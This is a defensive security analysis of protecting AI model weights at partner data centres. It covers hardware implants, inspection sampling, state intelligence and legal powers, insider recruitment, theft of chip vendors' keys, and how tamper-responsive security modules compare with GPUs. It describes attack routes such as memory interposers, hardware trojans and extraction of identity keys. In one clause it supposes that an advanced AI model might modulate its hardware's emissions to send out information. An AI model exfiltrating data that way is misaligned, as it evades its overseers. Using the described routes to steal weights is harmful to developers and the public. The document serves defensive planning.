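A developer using a large, audited cloud company can reasonably consider an attack ordered by management unlikely and concentrate on small groups of staff. That confidence rests on the company's incentives, and the GPU's attestation adds little to it. If the operator's incentives are unclear, the developer should assume that months of laboratory access will give the operator a CPU attestation key. Whether the same effort would yield a GPU's identity key is unknown, because nobody has published a serious attempt.

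## Checking for hardware implanted before delivery

Even a partner with honest staff can receive a server with an implant, which is hardware or firmware that an attacker secretly added or changed before delivery.

Attestation catches some of these changes. A verifier should reject a GPU with modified firmware, unless the attacker has stolen the vendor's signing keys or forced the vendor to use them. But a GPU's report doesn't list the server's components, so it looks the same whether or not the board has an extra one. It also cannot reveal a change made to the chip before the manufacturer installed the identity key, because the altered chip receives a genuine key.

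### What an attacker could alter at each stage

| Stage | Possible alteration | Would attestation show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | A hidden circuit, perhaps in a block licensed from another company | No |
| Fabrication | A change to the circuit as the factory makes the chip | No |
| Packaging and testing | An extra component inside the package, or theft of identity keys as the factory installs them | No |
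| Board assembly | An extra component on a data, power or management connection | No |
| Server integration | Altered memory modules, cables, network cards or firmware | Only if the CPU or GPU measures the altered firmware |
| Shipping | Parts added or swapped in transit | A swapped CPU or GPU, if the developer has a list of the originals, but not an added part |
| Spares | A replacement part altered before a technician fits it | A GPU that is not on the list, but usually not an altered memory module or power supply |
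| Returns | A used part altered before resale, or an identity key extracted from a chip that has left the site | No |

Lee and colleagues call malicious circuits added during design or fabrication "hardware trojans". A trojan can leak information through a hidden channel. The risk is growing because chip companies license parts of their designs from others and pay separate factories to make the chips. Factories test finished chips, but a chip can pass if its trojan rarely activates. If only one particular 64-bit number activates the trojan, for example, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

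These early changes are powerful but hard to make. The attacker has to get a circuit past the chip's designers or into a highly controlled factory, and usually can't choose which customer receives the altered chip.

An attacker can implant hardware more easily during board assembly and the later stages. These stages involve more suppliers, and an attacker who knows where a server is going can alter that server alone. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 experts, lists hardware supply-chain attacks, including tampering with cables, cooling and power systems, among the threats that the industry neglects. A sensor in a power supply could measure a chip's power consumption without touching any data connection or changing the chip's attestation.

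Server memory is probably the most useful place for an implant. An attacker with time to prepare could hide a device like the DDRop interposer inside a memory module, so nothing in the socket would look unusual. DDRop also requires control of the host's software, so the attacker would need altered firmware or an accomplice at the site.

An implant also has to get the stolen data out of the building. IAPS notes that frontier models are hard to remove covertly because they are so large. A 256-bit decryption key is only 32 bytes, so an implant that steals the key has much less to send, although the thief still needs the encrypted weights file.

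Spares and returns are easy to overlook because they arrive or leave one at a time, long after the original delivery. A developer should require the same checks for spares as for new servers. A returned GPU still contains its identity key. If the chip is still on the developer's approved list, someone in a repair depot could try to extract the key and use it to request the weights. The developer should remove the chip from the list before it leaves the site.

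### Documented interception and disputed reports

The best-documented case concerns network equipment. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINTs Hardest Targets*, a leaked internal article from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how NSA staff intercepted packages on their way to customers, installed beacons (implants that contact the agency) and sent the packages on. The article calls such interceptions "some of the most productive operations in TAO", the agency's hacking unit. In one case, a beacon called back after several months and let the agency explore the target's network.

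Leaked photographs showed NSA employees opening a Cisco box, according to Schneier on Security's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015). Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company began sending some equipment to fake addresses so that an interceptor would not know who the real customer was. Cisco said in its *Customer Recommendations* that the allegations it had reviewed contained no information about specific Cisco products.

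The NSA case is strong evidence that a state can open a shipment, alter the equipment and deliver it without alerting the buyer. But the NSA wanted access to networks, so the case doesn't show that anyone has used an implant to defeat confidential computing.

The evidence in the Supermicro case is much weaker. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had placed tiny chips on server boards that subcontractors in China made for Supermicro, an American company. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the report in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Supermicro hired outside investigators, who found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, but it did not produce an altered board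 for independent experts to examine with either article.

An implant like the one Bloomberg described is technically plausible, and attestation would probably miss an added chip that left the measured firmware unchanged. Bloomberg's report is therefore a useful test case for an inspection plan, although the attack it describes has not been confirmed.

China's accusation against NVIDIA concerns a different risk, a backdoor that the chip's maker builds in. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chips that report their location, but it published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors or remote "kill switches".

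The H20 allegation is unproven. NVIDIA's attestation could not prove or disprove it, because a developer who uses that attestation has to trust NVIDIA, which designs the chip, signs its firmware and publishes the measurements that the verifier expects.

### What the SL5 Standard requires

The draft SL5 Standard contains four controls that bear directly on implants:

- **SR-5(2), assessment before acceptance.** The buyer tests a sample of accelerators to check that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.
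- **SR-9(1), protection throughout development.** The chip maker uses anti-tamper measures during design, manufacture and integration.
- **SR-10, inspection.** The buyer physically inspects critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, analysis of materials and electrical tests.
- **SR-11, authenticity.** The buyer keeps out counterfeits by using lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers.

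SR-10 is the control most likely to find an extra part on a board. The tests that Thiergart and colleagues specify under SR-5(2) check whether the security features function, and a chip with a dormant trojan could pass all of them. Thiergart and colleagues justify SR-9(1) by warning that someone who modifies a chip during manufacture can bypass all its other security mechanisms. A developer can write SR-9(1) into a contract but has little ability to check what happens inside a chip factory.

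SR-11 has a gap for private companies. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme could supply some components, but a company can use it only when working under a government contract.

Under the draft's guidance, buyers should also pass their security requirements down to subcontractors and investigate fourth- and fifth-tier suppliers. This matters for servers because the company whose name is on the machine may not have made its boards, cables or power supplies.

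Thiergart and colleagues do not say how many accelerators to test or how often to repeat the physical inspections. They refer to NIST SP 800-161, the US government's guidance on supply-chain risk, for most of the detail. The NIST text for SR-10 lists some reasons to inspect, including a change in packaging, factory location or seller. A developer could add the arrival of any spare to that list.

### Apple's inspection of its own servers

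Apple has published one of the more detailed inspection processes for AI servers. Its Private Cloud Compute service runs AI models that are too large for an iPhone or Mac. In *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 announcement of the service, Apple assumes that an attacker may have physical access to a server and enough skill to defeat some of its hardware protections. NVIDIA's threat model excludes many such attacks.

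Apple's process starts at the factory, where staff record the components of each server, take high-resolution images of them, then seal the server and activate a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again against independent sources of data while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's keys, and users' devices will not send data to a server without one.

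According to EY's independent audit, *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), each server must pass five checks, and people from three separate Apple teams must take part, before it can receive a certificate. EY concluded that Apple's controls over this process were effective from May 2025 to April 2026, but it did not examine physical security in the buildings run by other companies that house some of the servers. Apple publishes a new audit every quarter, each covering the previous 12 months.

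A model developer could copy much of this. The hardest part would be getting reference images, because an inspector needs to know what an unaltered board looks like. Apple designed its own servers, but a developer using a partner's NVIDIA servers would need the images from NVIDIA and the server's manufacturer, and would have to update them whenever a supplier substituted a component.

Apple's second defence limits what one implant can learn about users. Apple routes requests so that an attacker cannot steer a particular user's data to a compromised server, and each server can decrypt only a small share of all requests. The same approach does not protect model weights. An eight-GPU server may hold an entire model, so an attacker who wants the weights may need to alter only one server.

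#### Private Cloud Compute on NVIDIA GPUs

In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending the service to Google's data centres. NVIDIA says the servers there use its Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing. Apple's own servers continue to run alongside them (InfoQ, 2026).

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two supply-chain protections for the new servers. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, so nobody can remove or rewrite an entry unnoticed. For components that could expose user data if compromised, it also requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors.

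The announcement does not mention component imaging, sealed servers or tamper switches. Nor does Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), which covers a conference talk by Apple's head of security engineering. According to the article, Apple's highest security level includes defences against hardware supply-chain attacks, and the measures listed for the Google servers are the same as in the announcement, namely the hardware inventory and the multiple roots of trust. The EY audit does not show whether the Google servers have other protections, because it describes servers with Apple's own chips and the audit period ended before the announcement.

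Apple or Google may still inspect the hardware without having said so. Apple promised more details in an update to its security guide later in 2026. Until Apple describes physical inspection of the NVIDIA servers, a developer should not cite the 2024 process as evidence that those servers are free of implants.

The two new protections are still useful. Google's Titan chip is a separate root of trust. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* explains that the chip sits between a server's startup code and the main chips that run it, including the CPU and the management controller. Malicious startup firmware would therefore have to get past Titan. A thief with a stolen Intel attestation key should also fail if the verifier requires matching evidence from Titan. The ledger should reveal when someone substitutes a different machine after registration.

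Both measures could miss a passive recorder on the memory bus. If the recorder was already there when Google registered the server, the ledger would list an altered machine. Apple says that it does not rely solely on confidential computing against attackers with privileged access outside the virtual machine.

### How many servers to inspect

Thorough inspection is slow, so a buyer may want to check only a sample. Suppose a partner receives 10,000 servers, an attacker has altered 10 of them, and the developer inspects 500 chosen at random. Each altered server has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 10 are left out is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the sample includes at least one altered server about 40% of the time. If the attacker has altered only one server, the sample includes it 5% of the time.

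An inspection finds an implant only if the sample includes an altered server and the inspector recognises the implant. The table assumes a 50% chance of recognition for illustration, but the true figure depends on the implant and the inspection method.

| Servers inspected | 10 altered: sample includes one | 10 altered: inspector finds it | 1 altered: sample includes it | 1 altered: inspector finds it |
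|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | 20% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 2,600 | 95% | 48% | 26% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The calculation multiplies by the recognition rate only once because it assumes that the implants are identical and that an inspector who misses one would miss them all. If the inspector had a separate chance of recognizing the implant in each altered server, the results for 10 servers would be better. The cautious assumption is more realistic for a well-hidden implant.

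Inspecting more servers cannot raise the chance of finding an implant above the chance that an inspector recognises one. A developer who expects custom implants should therefore spend some of the budget on better reference images and X-ray equipment. If a Trojan is added at the design stage, every chip contains it, so a sample of one is large enough, but the inspector may have almost no chance of recognising it.

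Sampling works much better if the attacker doesn't know which servers will run the model. Suppose the developer needs 100 of the 10,000 servers and picks them at random after delivery. An attacker who has altered one server has a 1% chance of getting it into the group. For a 50% chance of getting at least one into the group, the attacker would need to alter about 69. A random inspection of 500 servers would include at least one of those 69 about 97% of the time, although the inspector would still have to recognise the implant.

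The developer, rather than the operator, has to randomly choose which servers to inspect and which to assign to the model. An operator who chooses the sample can leave altered machines out of it, and one who assigns the servers can include an altered machine. If the partner orders 100 servers specifically for the model, random assignment is impossible, and anyone who sees the order knows which shipment to intercept. However, 100 servers are few enough for the developer to inspect every one.

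## Accounting for state intelligence services

An intelligence service can attempt every attack described so far and has powers that a rich company lacks. It can order a business to cooperate, legally send agents into a building, and punish anyone who discloses these actions.

These powers matter most in combination. A service could, for example, persuade a technician at a partner site to report which servers run the model. A year later, it might obtain an order that gives its engineers a week alone with one of those servers. By then it might already have a working interposer from an earlier operation, and an administrator it has recruited at the operator could give it control of the host. None of these steps is technically harder than DDRop or TEE.fail.

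States also spread the cost of their tools over many operations. RAND notes that a state's next attack therefore costs much less than estimates of the full development cost suggest. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public, so the lack of a known case of a state stealing weights through GPU hardware is only weak reassurance.

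A determined state can get chips to practice attacks on despite export controls. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive told senators on December 3, 2026 that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China. A laboratory there could use these chips to study attacks on the GPU package or its identity key.

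Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA had also warned about Chinese distillation of American models. In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's outputs. This doesn't require the weights, so the warning is evidence of strong Chinese demand for the models' capabilities, not of weight theft.

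### Recruited insiders

An intelligence service may gain the most by recruiting someone outside the partner site. Someone who runs the developer's verifier or key service could obtain the weights without attacking a chip, and a chip vendor employee with access to the vendor's signing systems could be even more useful. At the partner site, the obvious targets are the technician and the administrator, because the memory attacks need both physical access and control of the host.

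Intelligence services recruit people in ordinary ways. *Nvidia Scandal Raises New Concerns About Scale of Chinese Spying* (Martin and Heijmans, 2026) describes Taiwan's account of Chinese operatives who look for indebted soldiers on social media, lend them money and then press them for secrets and introductions to colleagues. The same approach could work on a data-centre technician.

In 2022, a US jury convicted a former Twitter manager of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he received a luxury watch and at least $300,000, and that a colleague looked up the private details of thousands of accounts. Both men had legitimate access. A state could recruit a partner's administrators in the same way, though confidential computing would stop them from simply looking up the weights the way the Twitter employees looked up accounts.

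AI companies say they face this threat now. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". In the same filing, Anthropic warned that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join. OpenAI said that it treats the protection of its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance".

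Senators also questioned NVIDIA's chief executive about his relationship with a former executive of another company, whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. The allegation shows why a developer's threat model should include people at the chip vendor as well as at the partner, though it is not evidence that anyone obtained NVIDIA's keys.

### What a government can order

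If a government orders the operator to hand over its copy of the weights, confidential computing helps because that copy is encrypted. To get usable weights from the operator, the government has to order it to give access to the machines and then carry out a technical attack. The developer, however, has the key, so a developer with staff or a subsidiary in the host country may be easier to compel than to hack.

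The table compares some of the main powers in the United States, China and the United Kingdom, where American cloud companies run data centres for AI.

| Country | Operator | Chip vendor | May the developer be told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Must help with a secret physical search if a court orders it under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA); must produce stored data it controls, including data held abroad, under the CLOUD Act | Unsettled: courts have disagreed about orders to help unlock a device | Not under a FISA order; under the CLOUD Act, yes, unless a court forbids it |
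| China | Must support and cooperate with intelligence work; agencies may requisition premises and install equipment | The same general duty applies to any organisation | No, if it would reveal secrets of intelligence work |
| United Kingdom | If it counts as a telecommunications operator, must help carry out a warrant to interfere with equipment | Officials may ask for help, but the enforceable duty falls on telecommunications operators | Generally no, without official permission |

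**United States.** A FISA search order can require a "landlord, custodian, or other specified person" to help agents search a property and keep the search secret. That wording fits a data-centre operator. However, the court must first find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, so the order is poorly suited to taking an ordinary American developer's weights. It could more easily be used against a developer controlled by a foreign government.

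Section 702 of FISA allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant for each target. In 2024, Congress extended it to service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which could include many data centres. Congress set that version to expire in April 2026, so the text now in force may differ. Section 702 covers foreign intelligence and does not allow the government to target American companies. It is less clear whether the government could use it to obtain a foreign developer's weights.

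The government's power over a chip vendor is harder to assess. In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software to help the FBI get into an attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. Another federal judge had refused a similar request, and the dispute never settled whether a court can make a company sign software that weakens its own product. An order to NVIDIA to sign altered GPU firmware would raise the same question.

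Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and to keep its secrets. Article 17 lets intelligence agencies requisition buildings and communications equipment and set up their own equipment there. The law refers to approval procedures for some measures but does not require a court to authorise them. Obstructing intelligence work can lead to up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

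Lawyers disagree about how far these duties go. Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, told US regulators in 2018 that Chinese law did not allow the state to force manufacturers to install backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, objected that the wording of the statutes is weak evidence of what a company could refuse in practice. Clarke's point matters more to someone deciding where to put model weights. A separate Chinese rule requires providers of network products to report newly discovered vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days, which may give the state early notice of flaws.

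Under the United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an equipment interference warrant can authorise officials to obtain communications or "any other information" from a machine, wording broad enough to include model weights. A minister issues the warrant for an intelligence service, and a judicial commissioner normally has to approve it. The legal definition of a telecommunications operator covers many cloud services, but it may not cover a landlord that supplies only space and power.

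The act also allows the government to require an operator to keep the ability to remove encryption that the operator applied. In February 2025, the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly used this power to demand access to encrypted iCloud backups. Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British users that month without confirming that it had received a notice. A partner that never had the weight-decryption key would be in a better position than Apple, because the developer, rather than the partner, would have applied the encryption.

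The American and British powers have legal limits and outside review that the Chinese law lacks. But a developer cannot rely on being warned of government demands in any of the three countries. A contract can require the partner to report them only where the law allows disclosure.

### Choosing a country for the weights

Up to four governments may have power over a deployment: those of the host country, the operator, the chip vendor and the developer. If a French developer used an American cloud company's servers in Britain, British officials could seek entry to the building and American courts could make demands of the operator. NVIDIA would also be under American jurisdiction, and would remain so even if the developer chose a British operator instead.

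The host government matters most for physical and insider attacks because it controls access to the building. It can stop a shipment at customs, search the premises or arrest staff who resist. RAND's estimates mostly leave out attacks by the host government.

A developer should keep its verifier and key service outside the host country and have them run by people whom the host government cannot easily compel. The developer can then refuse to release the key to more servers if something looks wrong. This arrangement does not recover weights already on a running server, and it does not help if the host state has a forged attestation that the verifier accepts.

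A state that controls the surrounding area can also collect a machine's emanations, the radio signals and power fluctuations its circuits produce. The host government could put a receiver in a neighbouring building or monitor the power line outside the fence, and attestation would not reveal it. Short secrets such as keys are a more realistic target than the weights. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible such side-channel attacks are. How far a signal travels depends on the walls, the power supply and the distance to the fence. A chip vendor does not control these, so facility standards address emanations. Thiergart and colleagues require shielding for this reason, and also because an advanced AI model might vary its own hardware's emissions to send out information.

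### The chip vendor's keys

A developer who relies on NVIDIA's attestation trusts NVIDIA everywhere at once. Someone who controls NVIDIA's own keys could potentially deceive every customer, and what they could do depends on which secret they have:

- **The firmware-signing key** makes malicious firmware acceptable to a genuine GPU. The attestation report should still contain an unfamiliar measurement, provided that the part of the chip that takes the measurement is intact. The attacker would also need to get that measurement onto the list of approved values.
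- **A certificate-signing key** makes a fake GPU look genuine. The attacker creates a new identity key, signs a certificate for it and reports whatever measurements the verifier expects.
- **Copies of the chips' own secrets**, if anyone kept them during manufacture, let an attacker imitate particular GPUs exactly.

A developer can limit the damage from the first two. It can keep its own record of approved measurements and delay accepting new ones. It can also list approved GPUs by public identity key instead of serial number, because an attacker with a certificate-signing key can copy a serial number but cannot produce the private key that matches a listed public key. Neither precaution helps against copied chip secrets or a weakness that a government makes NVIDIA put into an official release. Customers and researchers who examined the released firmware could find such a weakness, however.

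There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen these keys. Several other companies' experiences suggest how it could happen.

In 2011, attackers broke into RSA, whose SecurID tokens generated one-time login codes. Each token contained a secret seed, and RSA kept copies. Former employees later told Wired that the attackers had taken the seeds. RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attack on Lockheed Martin, a defence contractor, which said it had stopped the intrusion. A GPU maker or its factory would face the same risk if it kept copies of chip secrets, but there would be no equivalent database to steal if each secret existed only inside its chip. A developer should ask NVIDIA whether any copies are kept.

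**Gemalto.** Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2015 describe a British and American operation against Gemalto, a maker of SIM cards. The agencies looked for the cards' encryption keys as Gemalto sent them to mobile networks. Gemalto concluded that an operation had probably taken place but denied that it could have led to a massive theft of keys. Mobile networks need a copy of each SIM's secret key, but GPU customers need only public certificates, so NVIDIA has no reason to send them secrets. GPUs do share the risk at the factory, where equipment has to install or generate each chip's secret.

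In 2023, Microsoft disclosed that a Chinese hacking group had used a stolen signing key to forge login tokens and read email at about two dozen organisations, including US government agencies. A US government review board found that Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. This is the closest parallel to a stolen certificate-signing key, although the group also relied on a flaw in Microsoft's email service, which accepted a key meant only for consumer accounts when the group used it on organisations' accounts. The State Department noticed the intrusion in its email logs, but someone who stole weights in a single transfer might leave much less evidence.

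The extortion group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA in 2022, and criminals then used two stolen NVIDIA code-signing certificates to make malware look like legitimate Windows drivers. The certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted them. They were for Windows software and could not sign a GPU's internal firmware, and a company would normally guard its firmware signing keys more carefully. The theft still weakens a developer's assumption that only a state could reach a chip vendor's keys.

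The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970. They weakened many of the machines it sold to more than 100 governments, and the CIA kept control until 2018. Most employees did not know. A large public company such as NVIDIA would be harder to control in this way, and far more outsiders study its products. But the case shows that a state can secretly control a vendor for decades. The vendor's signature would not reveal this, because the vendor would be signing its own weakened design.

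The best technical response is to require evidence from a second company, as Apple does for its servers at Google. The second company should do its own engineering and be subject to a different government. Requiring evidence from two American vendors protects against the theft of one vendor's keys, but the US government might be able to compel both.

### Whether private companies can reach SL5 alone

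RAND wrote in 2024 that implementing all the SL5 measures would likely require help from the national security community. Nevo explains the argument in more detail in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo also co-wrote the RAND report, so the two are not independent opinions.

Part of Nevo's case is that an AI company suffers only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and that a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. A developer could spend the money despite these incentives, or a law could require all developers to spend it.

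The other part of the case for government help is stronger, because it concerns things that companies cannot easily buy even if they are willing to pay. The US government has withheld some anti-tamper technology because it is sensitive. Its agencies can test a site using unpublished software flaws and methods that commercial testers cannot reproduce. Nevo considers a highly secure AI data centre unlikely without government support, and proposes government-owned facilities costing tens of billions of dollars.

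Other specialists broadly agree. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority. A company can make theft harder, but it cannot threaten a foreign government with sanctions or retaliation. Nevo is also a senior author of this paper, and some of the other authors work for Irregular, a security company that the paper says could benefit from its recommendations.

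Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private background checks can ever be good enough for SL5, or whether companies will need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers. Their draft sets out what they consider the strongest vetting a private company can feasibly do. RAND's 2026 work on inference data centres is more optimistic, and it narrows the disagreement mostly to whether a company can vet its people and learn about state operations without official help.

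The help now available to companies against foreign spies may not be enough. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that US military investigators say they provide such help, but that some executives find it one-sided.

The leading developers are also some way from SL5. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official, said that neither was fully at SL3. Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

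A state might therefore target the developer instead of the partner site, if the developer's own copy is easier to steal. Making the partner site far more secure than the developer's own would do little to stop such a state. A weaker partner still adds risk, since it gives the state another copy to attack and another group of people to recruit. If the site is abroad, the developer's own government may be unable to vet the staff or inspect the building without the host government's consent.

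## Comparing a GPU with a tamper-responsive security module

Banks have to keep secret keys on machines that their own staff could take apart, so they use hardware security modules. The strongest of these have a tamper response, which means that they act automatically, usually by erasing their secrets, when they sense physical intrusion. The idea is decades old, and in the late 1990s Tech Monitor reported that IBM's 4758 card had become the first product to reach the highest level of the US government's certification for commercial security hardware. A GPU has nothing comparable, partly because a hot chip full of data is much harder to protect than a small card that holds a few keys.

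### How IBM's 4770 resists the person holding it

The 4770 is IBM's latest module of this kind, a PCIe card for mainframes and ordinary servers. The security policy that IBM (2023) published for certification describes a tamper-detection envelope around the circuits, but IBM does not explain how it makes the envelope. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes two usual methods, measuring the electrical resistance of a conductive mesh or the capacitance of a conductor that winds back and forth around the enclosure. A drill or probe that breaks or disturbs the conductor changes the measurement and sets off the alarm.

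An attacker could also try to disrupt the card without piercing it, so the card monitors temperature and voltage too. It has two levels of response:

| Condition | Card stops but keeps its secrets | Card erases its secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | Below 0°C | Below −38°C |
| High temperature | Above 83°C | Above 90°C |
| 5-volt supply | Below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V | Above 6.28 V |
| Battery | No such response | Below 2.4 V or above 4.2 V |
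| Penetration of the envelope | No such response | Any |

These limits guard against cold boot attacks and fault injection. The battery keeps the sensors working when the card is unplugged. The card erases its secrets when the battery gets too low, so an attacker can't disable the sensors by waiting for it to run down.

The erasure takes less than a millisecond because the card has very little to erase. Its own private keys are in flash memory, encrypted with a key held in a special fast-erasing memory. Customers' keys are mostly on the host's disks, also encrypted. Once the card has destroyed the few keys in the fast-erasing memory, a thief can't decrypt the rest. The tamper hardware does this without help from the application's firmware, so crashing the application doesn't prevent it.

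A severe alarm permanently disables the 4770. The owner can buy a new card and restore the keys if the administrators had exported the key that encrypts them. Other makers choose a milder response. Thales' *Tamper Protection* describes a Luna module that locks until "the appropriate authority" clears the alarm or someone resets the module. This makes a false alarm less disruptive, but at a partner site the developer, not the operator, would need to be that authority.

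### What FIPS 140-3 requires at Levels 3 and 4

AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide to the US standard FIPS 140-3 for one of the company's chips, and a summary by the testing laboratory atsec (2019) give these requirements for the top two levels:

| Area | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Strong enclosure or coating, with detection and erasure at removable covers and doors | Detection and erasure for the entire enclosure |
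| Abnormal temperature and voltage | Either built-in protection or laboratory tests showing that the module stays secure | Built-in protection |
| Fault injection | No specific physical requirement | Protection required |
| Power and electromagnetic measurements | Tests of the module's countermeasures | Tests of the module's countermeasures |
| Operator login | Identifies the individual | Uses more than one factor |

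Two versions of IBM's old 4758 illustrate the first row. The Level 4 version had a conductive mesh. The Level 3 version relied mainly on a contact that detected when someone opened the cover, so it protected less well against an attacker who went in through the side.

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the standard that modules are certified against, states that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". Its examples of attackers are hackers, political activists and economic competitors. It does not mention intelligence services, so even a Level 4 certificate is only weak evidence that a device would withstand an OC5 operation.

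The standard also protects keys and similar secrets, not everything a chip processes. The manufacturer decides which components to submit. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) includes several products that are only part of a larger chip, such as a Qualcomm encryption engine and a Kioxia "Crypto Sub-Chip". A GPU maker could likewise certify its security processor and leave the HBM outside the certified boundary. A developer offered a certified GPU should ask whether the boundary includes the HBM and whether an alarm erases the weights.

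Certificates also expire. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) rated the 4770 at Level 4 under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, with an end date of September 21, 2026. NIST moves such certificates to a historical list after that date and tells government agencies not to buy from it. On November 30, 2026, NIST was still reviewing two versions of the 4770 for FIPS 140-3. The card did not become weaker in September, but a contract that requires a current Level 4 certificate may exclude it for now.

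The 4770's certificate covers only specific firmware, and any other version needs its own validation. The same restriction would be awkward for a GPU, whose firmware and drivers change often, because the operator might have to choose between certified firmware and the latest security fix.

### Successful attacks on protected devices

In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys from IBM's Level 4 card, the 4758, without touching its mesh, by exploiting a flaw in the banking software that ran on it. An insider with one particular permission needed about 20 minutes with the card, then about two days of computation on a $995 circuit board. The certificate covered the hardware and its low-level software but not the banking application. A tamper-responsive GPU would be similarly vulnerable if an attacker could make the model server send out weights.

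Simple attacks can get past the physical protection. In 2008, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson, also at Cambridge, examined two widely used payment terminals that had passed certification. On one, a paper clip pushed through a hole in the casing could reach a data line without setting off the tamper sensors.

A patient attacker can get through even a mesh with no gaps. In 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky, an American chip specialist, described getting through the mesh on an Infineon security chip and reading its data with a fine needle. The attack took about six months to develop. Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible but thought it required too much skill to affect many users. That reasonably reassures someone with one key on a laptop, but it is much less reassuring for the owner of a frontier model.

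Some attacks don't disturb the sensors. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab recovered a secret key from a YubiKey, a small login device, by measuring the electromagnetic emissions of its chip. The flaw had gone undetected through about 80 high-level certification evaluations over 14 years, and it affected FIPS-certified YubiKeys too.

Nobody had publicly broken the current Level 4 devices when *Technical Options* appeared in April 2025. Only IBM and a small American company, Private Machines, sold them, and both published little about how their protection worked, so outsiders had less to study. *Technical Options* still judges that states can probably defeat the best enclosures, although it cannot estimate the cost per device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists protection against state-level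 attackers as an open challenge.

### How a GPU differs

| | IBM 4770 | Blackwell GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the secret | Kilobytes of keys | Up to 288 GB of plaintext weights |
| Heat | At most 75 W, the limit for a PCIe slot | Up to 1,200 W for a B200 |
| Cooling | Heat can pass through a sealed case | Needs strong airflow or liquid at the chip |
| Connections | PCIe, serial ports and battery | PCIe, NVLink and a high-current power supply |
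| Repair | Owner replaces the whole card | Technicians open the server and replace parts |
| Cost of a false alarm | One card, and the work of restoring its keys | An interrupted service, or an expensive GPU if the response destroys the chip |
| Tamper sensors | Envelope, temperature, voltage and battery | None in NVIDIA's published threat model |
| Response to intrusion | Erases its keys and stops working permanently | None in NVIDIA's published threat model |
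| Certification | Level 4 under FIPS 140-2; FIPS 140-3 review under way | No Level 4 certificate as of April 2025 |

Heat makes even the simple sensors harder to use on a GPU. The 4770 treats temperatures above 83°C as suspicious, but a busy GPU can approach that in normal use. The 4770 also treats an unusually rapid temperature change as an attack, but a GPU's temperature changes quickly when a job starts or stops. A GPU's limits would have to be looser, which would let an attacker change the temperature further or faster without triggering them.

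### Why protecting the key does not protect loaded weights

A developer could keep the weight-decryption key inside an IBM 4770, which stops a thief from copying the key off an ordinary server. The card can also require several administrators to sign some commands, which makes it harder for one bribed employee to change the settings.

The GPU needs plaintext weights to run the model. If the module releases the decryption key to the confidential virtual machine, the key and then the decrypted weights exist outside the module. If the module keeps the key and decrypts the weights itself, it outputs them in plaintext. In both cases, the plaintext weights end up in the GPU's HBM.

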